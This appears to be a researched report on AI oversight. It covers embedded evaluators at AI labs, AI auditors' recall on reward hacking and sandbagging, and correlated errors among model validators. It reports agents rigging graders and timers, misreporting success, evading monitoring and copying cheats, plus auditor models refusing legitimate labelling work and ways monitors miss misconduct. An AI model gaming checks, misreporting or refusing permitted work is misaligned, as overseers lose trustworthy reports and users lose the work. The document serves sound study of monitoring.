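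Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

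OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them. It may publicly explain the limits of its access, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's narrower job, a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

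Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilot looked much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought well of the four assessors and was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise.

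Staff time for such arrangements costs little by the standards of AI development. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, METR's six people at Anthropic cost $3 million a year and Apollo's team costs $1 million for its four months. The developer may not have to pay, as METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses significant amounts of free tokens. Each outside organisation is also another place from which secrets can leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

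Investigators with inside access still need AI analysts. At the reading speed assumed earlier, six people reading full-time could read only 240 transcripts of a million tokens each in a year. A developer benefits mainly from their judgment about where to look and their freedom to look there.

### Too few and too close?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

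METR's small size is a constraint. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes a statement that METR, similar organisations and the companies' own safety teams feel "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. But a small team can do useful work on a narrow question. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities. At $500,000 per person per year, their time cost less than $60,000. A single METR employee had earlier found several vulnerabilities in a three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring. These tests are weak evidence about whether six people can monitor a whole company.

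On independence, Gyges points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's rules are stricter about money than about social ties. For example, it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. By contrast, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, but says that pooled or government funding would be better.

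An evaluator that relies on invitations from AI companies has a reason to be tactful even if no one pays it. The August investigators wrote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions. They still stand by their conclusions.

METR has shown that it will disagree with its host in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That disagreement was much easier to publish than a finding that the models were dangerous would have been.

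Nobody has a good answer to the point about authority. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Before these arrangements, METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to be auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight. Cotra, one of the August investigators, thinks talk of "auditing" is premature for a different reason. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Without them, even a government inspector with full legal powers would have no agreed standard to apply.

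If evaluators can't give orders and have no standard to apply, their main contribution is evidence that other people can examine. More access does not guarantee that they can publish more of it. In August, with limited access, METR published a detailed account and reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important beyond what the text noted. In November, after a high-access assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on METR's word.

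## A test of AI auditors on labelled transcripts

METR could not measure the error rate of the AI analysts in its $400,000 investigation without transcripts that people had already labelled. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, the political scientists Hall and Thompson (2026) used such transcripts to test five AI models as auditors. An auditor here is a validator that reads the transcript of a finished task and judges whether the agent misbehaved.

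### The labelled transcripts

Hall and Thompson built on *MALT* (2025), a collection METR had published a year earlier. *MALT*, short for Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts, contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. METR had begun using AI monitors when it evaluated new models and wanted to know how reliable the monitors were.

The misconduct in the collection is mainly reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating the scoring instead of doing the task. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test, for example to hide a dangerous skill.

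| Group | Transcripts | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking that models did unprompted | 103 | METR searched for odd scores and telltale words, and people read each hit |
| Sandbagging and similar behaviour | 1,505 | METR instructed a model to do it |
| Confirmed harmless | 1,014 | People read them |
| Presumed harmless | 8,229 | Nobody checked them individually |

A few dozen other transcripts show milder unprompted behaviour, such as giving up early.

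METR looked for natural cases of serious sandbagging and found none, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage its tasks, refuse them on a pretext or imitate a weaker model. Claude often mentioned these instructions in its written reasoning. Because this would have revealed the sandbagging to the auditors, METR had another model remove the mentions. A spot check of 100 transcripts found no faulty edits.

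Examples of naturally occurring misconduct are scarce across this field. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection* (2026) reports that earlier work on detecting reward hacks covered only a few kinds of hack, partly because researchers struggled to obtain examples.

All of MALT comes from test tasks. Hall and Thompson added a second set of transcripts in which agents did risky things while working for real users.

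### What the auditors caught

METR's 2025 test also used two of the five auditors, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were newer.

Hall and Thompson also wanted to include Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to label the transcripts. The researchers suspect that different instructions would probably have solved this, but they kept close to METR's wording so that the two studies would be comparable. A developer should try a model on real transcripts before relying on it as an auditor, because an unnoticed refusal is a missed case. Transcripts about hacking or sabotage are probably the most likely to cause refusals.

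At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking (98% for GPT-5) and around 80% of the sandbagging (the range was 71% to 81%), according to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*. In METR's own test, the best auditors had caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging at the same false-positive rate.

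So sandbagging was about as hard to detect as it had been a year earlier. Recall on reward hacking rose by about eleven points, but the rise is hard to interpret. GPT-5 was already METR's best auditor, so newer models can't be the whole explanation. METR had run it with extended reasoning switched off, which may have lowered its recall. The sample is also small. Out of 103 transcripts, 87% is about 90 and 98% is about 101, so the improvement could come from only eleven transcripts. METR released only the transcripts of tasks that were already public, so the later test may have used fewer than 103.

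One case that every auditor caught involved o3, an OpenAI model. Asked to build a system that could solve a programming problem, o3 instead altered the grading function so that every answer would pass. It wrote in its reasoning that the scorer would now believe every submission was correct. OpenTools notes that auditors missed subtler cases.

Some of the cheating missed in METR's test was obvious. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, instead tampered with the clock that timed it. The auditor, o4-mini, rated the transcript 0 out of 10 for cheating and praised the agent's legitimate improvements. METR knew about such misses only because it had found the cases in other ways. Checking for suspiciously good scores costs almost nothing, so a developer that buys an AI auditor should keep doing simple checks like this.

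METR thinks better instructions and more capable models would fix many of these failures. It put little effort into its instructions and used the same ones for every auditor. Both studies therefore probably understate what a well-prepared auditor could do on these transcripts.

### Five false alarms for every real one

METR chose a false-positive rate of 5% because that was roughly the share of transcripts its staff had time to review during an evaluation. Whether 5% is tolerable depends on the share of transcripts that are bad, which is far higher in the test than in ordinary use. The sandbagging test contains 1,505 bad transcripts and 1,014 harmless ones. At that rate, an auditor with 80% recall would flag about 1,204 bad transcripts and 51 harmless ones, so 96% of the transcripts it flagged would be bad.

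Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad, and an auditor with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The auditor flags 98 of the bad transcripts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 17% of the transcripts it flags are bad, although its error rates are the same as before. The table shows results for the same auditor on 10,000 transcripts at several base rates.

| Share of transcripts that are bad | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
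|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7,840 | 100 | 99% |
| 10% | 980 | 450 | 69% |
| 1% | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 2% |

The top row is plausible. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on one early set of tasks. But base rates may be falling. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, each remaining case will be more expensive to find.

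OpenTools summarises the problem at scale as 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. With 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, that ratio implies a base rate of about 3.3%. At a base rate of 1%, there would be five false alarms for every catch.

An auditor can still save a lot of money at that ratio. Suppose the auditor costs $1 per transcript, and a person paid $100 an hour takes half an hour to review each alarm. For the 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad, running the auditor costs $10,000 and reviewing its 593 alarms costs $29,650, or about $400 per bad transcript caught. Having people read every transcript would cost $500,000, or $5,000 per catch even if they caught all 100 bad ones.

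The auditor leaves two bad transcripts among the 9,407 it did not flag. Reading all of those would cost about $470,000, or $235,000 for each case found. A developer could instead set the auditor to flag more, but Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through. They conclude that using the models they could test doesn't look feasible where catching nearly every case is very important.

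Large companies have to operate at far lower false-positive rates than 5%. At 5%, ten million harmless sessions would produce 500,000 false alarms. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 125 people a year. OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents, for example, produced moderate alerts for at most about 0.01% of sessions. Recall at a 5% false-positive rate is little guide to recall at 0.01%. METR wrote that its auditors left significant room for improvement where reviewers could accept very few false alarms. The auditors also rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, so there are few intermediate settings to choose from.

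Paying for more investigation time does not always help either. *How good are slop vestigators* tested AI models as incident investigators. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 29% with ten minutes to about 49% with two hours, but GPT-6 Astra did worse with two hours than with thirty minutes.

### Estimating how common misconduct is

Hall and Thompson are much more optimistic about using AI auditors to measure how common misconduct is. For that purpose, it is enough to know roughly how many false alarms to expect and subtract them, without knowing which alarms are false.

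An auditor flags some bad transcripts and some harmless ones, so

flagged rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate.

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose an auditor with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 8% of transcripts. The true rate of misconduct is then (8% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or about 3.5%, which is less than half the flagged rate. Out of 10,000 transcripts, about 353 would contain misconduct. The auditor would flag 318 of those and 482 harmless ones, 800 in all.

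The formula requires the auditor's error rates on the transcripts being checked, and a small error in the assumed false-positive rate distorts the estimate more than a large error in the assumed recall. The table shows the true rate when the auditor flags 8% of transcripts and its error rates differ from those assumed.

| Actual false-positive rate | Actual recall | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 3.5% |
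| 5% | 70% | 4.6% |
| 4% | 90% | 4.7% |
| 6% | 90% | 2.4% |
| 7% | 90% | 1.2% |

A one-point change in the false-positive rate shifts the estimated rate of harmful transcripts as much as a twenty-point change in recall. MALT has only 1,014 confirmed harmless transcripts on which to measure the false-positive rate. If the measured rate is 5%, sampling error means the actual one could easily be anywhere from 3.7% to 6.3%, which puts the true rate of harmful transcripts anywhere from about 2% to 5%. Labelling more harmless transcripts would narrow that range, but auditing more transcripts would not.

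For the same reason, the method fails when misconduct is very rare. If one transcript in 10,000 is bad, the auditor flags 5.01% of all transcripts instead of the 5% it would flag if none were bad, a difference too small to detect. Hall and Thompson's optimism therefore applies to common misconduct like reward hacking, which may turn up in several percent of transcripts, but not to the rare, deliberate sabotage that AI control is mainly meant to prevent.

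A change in the rate of misbehaviour is easier to measure than the rate itself. If the flagged rate falls from 8% to 6.3% between two months, the true rate has fallen by 1.7 percentage points divided by 0.85, or 2 percentage points. The answer is almost the same if the false-positive rate is really 7%, because the error affects both months equally. A developer could use this comparison to test whether a new model misbehaves less than the last one, as long as the auditor and the kind of work stay the same and the new model's harmless transcripts look no more suspicious than the old one's.

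Human review can also remove the need to know the false-positive rate. Suppose reviewers read 100 of the 800 flagged transcripts, chosen at random, and find that 40 are bad. Then about 40% of the flagged 8%, or 3.2% of all transcripts, are bad ones that the auditor caught. Dividing by the auditor's 90% recall gives an estimate that about 3.6% of all transcripts are bad, with a margin from roughly 2.7% to 4.4%. At $50 per transcript, this review costs $5,000, which seems a better use of money than running the auditor again. It also works better for rarer misconduct, although reviewers then have to read more flagged transcripts to find any real cases.

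*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports estimates that Transluce made by having AI judges read 8,600 real coding sessions. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in around 2% of the sessions, and a similar share contained serious attempts to evade monitoring. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one of them.

The Transluce team spot-checked the severe cases by hand in a sample of 100 runs, revised its instructions several times and then had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, challenge every severe flag. An auditor with a 5% false-positive rate would have flagged at least 5% of the sessions. The whole procedure flagged 2%, so its false-positive rate must be far lower. But the second model can't recover cases that the first judge missed. If the judges caught 80% of the serious cases and raised no false alarms, the true rate of serious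 cases would be about 2.5%.

### Whether the error rates carry over

The 80% figure for sandbagging deserves the least trust. Nearly all the sandbagging transcripts come from one model that METR told to sandbag, and METR warns that the examples are often obvious. A model that hid its abilities for its own reasons might look much like a weaker model doing its best. METR advises against relying on such auditors to catch sandbagging.

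Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a harder test. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team had to identify them. The second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones, even though it could study the models' internal workings and retrain them, which an auditor that only reads transcripts cannot do.

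METR suggests comparing a model's performance across many tests, which may reveal a pattern even when no single transcript looks wrong. Stein, Brown and colleagues argue in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges who read one transcript at a time miss failures that show up only across several. The 98% and 80% figures don't cover such misconduct.

Some of the human labels are also wrong. METR estimates that 6% of the transcripts presumed harmless, or about 490, are mislabelled, nearly three times the 171 in which people confirmed natural misconduct. METR was right to leave the unchecked transcripts out of its test, because a perfect auditor would have flagged those 490 and appeared to have a false-positive rate of 6%.

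But leaving out the unconfirmed cases creates a bias in the other direction. METR's searches found the confirmed cases, so these are probably easier to spot than the rest. If an auditor caught 98% of the 171 confirmed cases but only half of the other 490, its recall on natural misconduct would be about 62%. People can also disagree about what counts as misconduct. A MALT transcript counts as bad if the agent attempted something, whether or not it succeeded, and METR says this is sometimes open to interpretation.

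The mix of models is also uneven. According to METR's breakdown, two Claude models produced 988 of the 1,014 confirmed harmless transcripts, while o3 produced more than 40% of the reward hacking. The 5% false-positive rate was therefore measured almost entirely on those two Claude models, and auditors might flag another model's harmless work more or less often. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether auditors favour models from their own company.

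An auditor's error rates can change sharply depending on what it reads. In METR's test, hiding the agent's written reasoning made little difference to the detection of reward hacking but lowered the detection of sandbagging. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) reports that when Anthropic investigated its own incidents, it found that hiding the reasoning improved detection. A monitor flagged about 50% of Claude's actions without seeing Claude's reasoning but about 1% with it, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was only a simulation. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research that also found monitoring can fail when an AI's reasoning is the main clue.

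A shift like that would distort an estimate of how common misconduct is without anyone noticing. If 3.5% of transcripts are bad and recall has dropped from 90% to 50%, the auditor flags about 6.6%, and the formula, still using 90%, gives a true rate of 1.9%. The developer would believe misconduct had nearly halved. To guard against this, it could have people label some of its own recent transcripts whenever the models or the work change. At $50 each, labelling 500 costs $25,000. If 475 of them are harmless, the developer can estimate the false-positive rate to within about two percentage points. Measuring recall costs more when misconduct is rare, because at a base rate of 1% the same 500 transcripts would contain only about five bad ones.

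## When the checking model makes the same mistakes

A developer that doesn't trust one validator can add a second and act on an alarm from either. But if the second tends to miss the same problems as the first, it adds much less than you would expect from its recall alone.

Suppose each validator misses a share m of harmful actions, and their misses have correlation ρ. The correlation is 0 if a miss by one validator makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if both miss exactly the same actions. The share of harmful actions that both miss is then

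m² + ρm(1 − m).

If each validator misses 10% of harmful actions (m = 10%), both miss 1% of them when their errors are independent and 5.5% when ρ = 0.5. When ρ = 0.5, the added validator catches 90% of all harmful actions but only 45% of those the existing validator misses. The developer gains only these additional catches by paying for the added validator.

### Choosing a second validator

A weaker validator can be the better purchase. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a version of the formula for models with different error rates. If one validator misses a share p and the other a share q, both miss

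pq + ρ√(p(1 − p))√(q(1 − q)).

The table applies it to a developer whose existing validator misses 10% of harmful actions.

| Added validator | Correlation with the existing one | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| Misses 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Misses 50% | 0 | 5% |
| Misses 25% | 0 | 2.5% |
| Misses 10% | 0 | 1% |

Alongside the existing validator, an independent one that misses 25% of harmful actions catches more than a strong one whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the existing validator's. Even an independent validator that misses half of them does slightly better than the strong one. But the advantage disappears if the validator that misses 25% has a correlation of just 0.23 with the existing one. In that case, 5.5% of harmful actions get past both, the same as with the strong validator.

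False alarms also affect which validator is worth adding. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, each check costs $0.01, each alarm costs $5 and the false-positive rate is 1%. Adding the independent validator that misses 25% catches 7.5 more harmful actions on average and costs about $59,500, mostly because nearly all its false alarms are new. This works out to about $7,900 per extra catch, compared with $670 for the original validator. The strong validator catches only 4.5 more. But if its false alarms also have a correlation of 0.5 with the original validator's, many of them fall on actions that reviewers would have examined anyway, and it costs about $34,800, or $7,700 per extra catch. The independent validator catches three more harmful actions than the strong one, at about $8,300 each, so it is still the better buy if a harmful action does more damage than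 that.

A developer can compare candidates without estimating ρ by running each one on known problems that the existing validator missed. With 100 such problems, it can measure the share that a candidate catches to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to tell 45% from 75%. If a check costs $1 per transcript, testing each candidate costs $100, but finding the 100 problems costs more.

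### How often models make the same mistakes

Two large studies in 2025 found that language models' mistakes overlap far more than chance would predict. In one of them, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13%.

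This percentage covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it differs from ρ. It matters when a validator works out its own answer and compares it with the agent's, since two different wrong answers would still raise an alarm. Suppose the agent and the validator are each wrong on 10% of questions with ρ = 0.5, so both are wrong on 5.5%. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, 3.3% of the agent's answers are wrong and raise no alarm. If they match a third of the time, the figure is 1.8%.

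Using models from different companies did little to avoid shared mistakes on Helm. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy had a much larger effect. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. A shared company and a shared architecture mattered more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where they added about 7 and 8 points respectively. One pair on Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any connection between them.

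Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity called CAPA, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often just by being right. It is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A CAPA score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. For two validators that either flag an action or don't, and that have equal miss rates, CAPA equals ρ. Two independent validators that each miss 10% of harmful actions give the same verdict on 82% of them. If each still misses 10% but both miss the same 5.5%, they give the same verdict on 91%. This is halfway between the 82% expected by chance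 and 100%, so CAPA is 0.5.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. If it continues, a developer that upgrades both its agent and its validator will benefit less from the validator than the two models' separate scores suggest.

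Measurements from 2026 mostly agree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For k judges with average correlation ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

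k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Nine judges are therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to more than 2.6. The first five provide nearly all the benefit. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the 51 may have questionable labels.

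On Kohli's three sets of sentences, the panel's majority vote beat the best single judge once, by 0.2 percentage points, and lost by 2.5 and 6.5 points on the other two. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar failure. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Voting is a poor way to combine validators because it discards a correct alarm that only one validator raises. Acting on any alarm would keep it, but reviewers would also have to check every validator's false alarms.

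Correlations can be higher still in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Using a different kind of model may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper model built for making decisions. A developer who wants a checker that makes different mistakes may do better with a human reviewer or a simple automatic test than with another model.

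Gorbett and colleagues tested whether changing the model family helps. They had 15 models from five families judge the same true and false claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models' activity it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer learns far more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

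Asking two models opposite questions is also a cheap way to find some shared errors when nobody knows the right answers. If both models say that 61 is smaller than 72 and, when asked separately, that 61 is larger than 72, they share an error, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is true. The method can't detect errors where both models confidently choose the false claim, and these were a large share of the more consistent readers' errors.

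### Whether judges favour their own family

Overlapping mistakes also affect how models grade each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its score, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but the link remained for every judge after they adjusted for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

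Researchers had already reported that AI judges can favour text they wrote themselves. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when it didn't know who had written which answer.

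If a Qwen judge prefers Qwen's answers, the cause may be favouritism, or the answers may be better. To separate the two, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared the support that the same answers received from different judges, over 9,312 judgments. In all four model families tested, answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in their own family than from the other judges. Much of this seems to come from familiarity, since their own family's wording was about twice as predictable to judges, word for word. The order of the answers had a much larger effect, and swapping the two changed the winner in 55% of comparisons.

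Other evidence suggests that favouritism is weaker than it looks. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier experiments with a control. Where a judge's own answer was wrong or worse than its rival's, they replaced it with another model's similarly poor answer and asked the judge to choose again. Judges chose the replacement nearly as often, so about 90% of the measured self-preference came from their uncertainty on hard questions. With this control, half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no preference among judges for answers from their own model family, for any of three answer-writing models. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* found that coding agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 did not rate their own company's code more favourably.

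Roytburg and colleagues' result largely clears the judges of bias, but it offers limited reassurance to someone buying a validator, because a judge that can't solve the problem still accepts the wrong answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) likewise found that models favoured their own wrong answers mainly on tasks they had failed. A same-family validator is likely to fail many of the tasks the agent fails. That paper also found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of this once they added their control.

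How a developer asks for the check can matter more than which model does the checking. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions both in a fresh conversation and in the conversation where the model had just acted. In one coding test, the chance that a model rated working code above broken code was 99% in a fresh conversation and 89% when it rated the code in the same reply in which it wrote it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation and 0 right after leaking them. Just telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

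Developers may be tempted to continue the conversation because it saves the cost of processing the transcript again. At a hypothetical $5 per million tokens, rereading a million-token transcript costs $5, a tenth of the $50 assumed earlier for half an hour of human review. When Khullar and colleagues tested the continued conversation on code from another model, accuracy stayed at 99%, so a developer that tests its validator only on other models' work may never notice the loss of accuracy.

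### Cheating that spreads through a team

In the cases so far, models made the same mistakes because they are alike. Agents that work together can also copy each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

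When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Whether agents saw any cheats mattered more than how many they saw. In one experiment, seeing a single accepted cheat raised gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

Rejecting the cheat gave little protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer running on the same model as the workers approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a recall above 99%. The workers then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always with the reviewer's rejection beside it, and 59 of the 172 (about a third) still cheated. Reversing an acceptance after an audit helped somewhat, cutting copying of the cheat from 96% to 68%.

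Counting catches leaves out this effect. If six teammates see a rejected cheat and 34% of them then cheat, the validator has about two more cheats to catch. If the validator misses the cheat and the record marks it as accepted, 94% of the six would cheat, adding between five and six more. In a team that shares its work, a miss can therefore do much more damage than the single loss in the break-even rule, and even a catch creates more work for the validator.

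Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating doesn't always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

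Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a test that honest work could not pass. But something similar happened in a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents working on 71 open problems. According to DeepMind's account, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), the agents had correctly solved 37 problems in about an hour when one found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to pass the grader on the other 34. A validator that reviewed the work once a day would have found all 34 false solutions already in place.

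These results are a reason to keep validators outside the team they check. Vaid's reviewer judged each submission and stayed accurate, while the workers who read the shared record did not. Vaid did not test a reviewer that had read a record full of accepted cheats, but such a reviewer would see the same apparent permission to cheat that swayed the workers. When GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the Hugging Face incident, in which it had taken part, one analyst treated the other agents' approval as a reason not to worry. A validator that sees none of the team's messages may not understand what an agent is doing, so a sensible compromise is to let it read the record as evidence in a fresh conversation, without joining the team.

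Starting a new agent also seems to limit how much cheating spreads from one task to the next. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Warnings were the cheapest measure tested. With one cheater in the record and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and the rule, cut this to 12, and two messages cut it to 2. But 82% of agents still cheated if the warning came after the record had marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests that researchers test whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. Removing them would cost almost nothing,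 so a developer could reasonably try it before the results are in.

### The case for a validator from the same family

Even so, a developer has good practical reasons to use its own models as validators. A leading developer's models are among the most capable available, and the developer can run them at cost without sending confidential transcripts to a competitor. Vaid's reviewer also shows that a validator can share a model with the agents it checks and still catch nearly everything, at least when the rule is clear and the violation is visible in the code.

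The correlations from Gorbett and colleagues make the case look stronger. Suppose the existing validator and any added one each miss 10% of harmful actions. With an added validator from the same family and a correlation of 0.36, both miss the same 4.2% of harmful actions. With one from another family and a correlation of 0.26, that falls to 3.3%, so the outside validator catches about one more harmful action in every 100. This advantage disappears if the outside validator misses more than about 15% of harmful actions by itself.

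How much more a developer should pay for an outside validator depends on how much damage each harmful action does. In the earlier example with 100 harmful actions, the checks cost $10,000. If a harmful action does $1,000 of damage, the outside validator prevents about $900 more in losses, so it is worth only 9% more per check. If a harmful action does $100,000 of damage, it prevents $90,000 more and is worth up to ten times as much per check.

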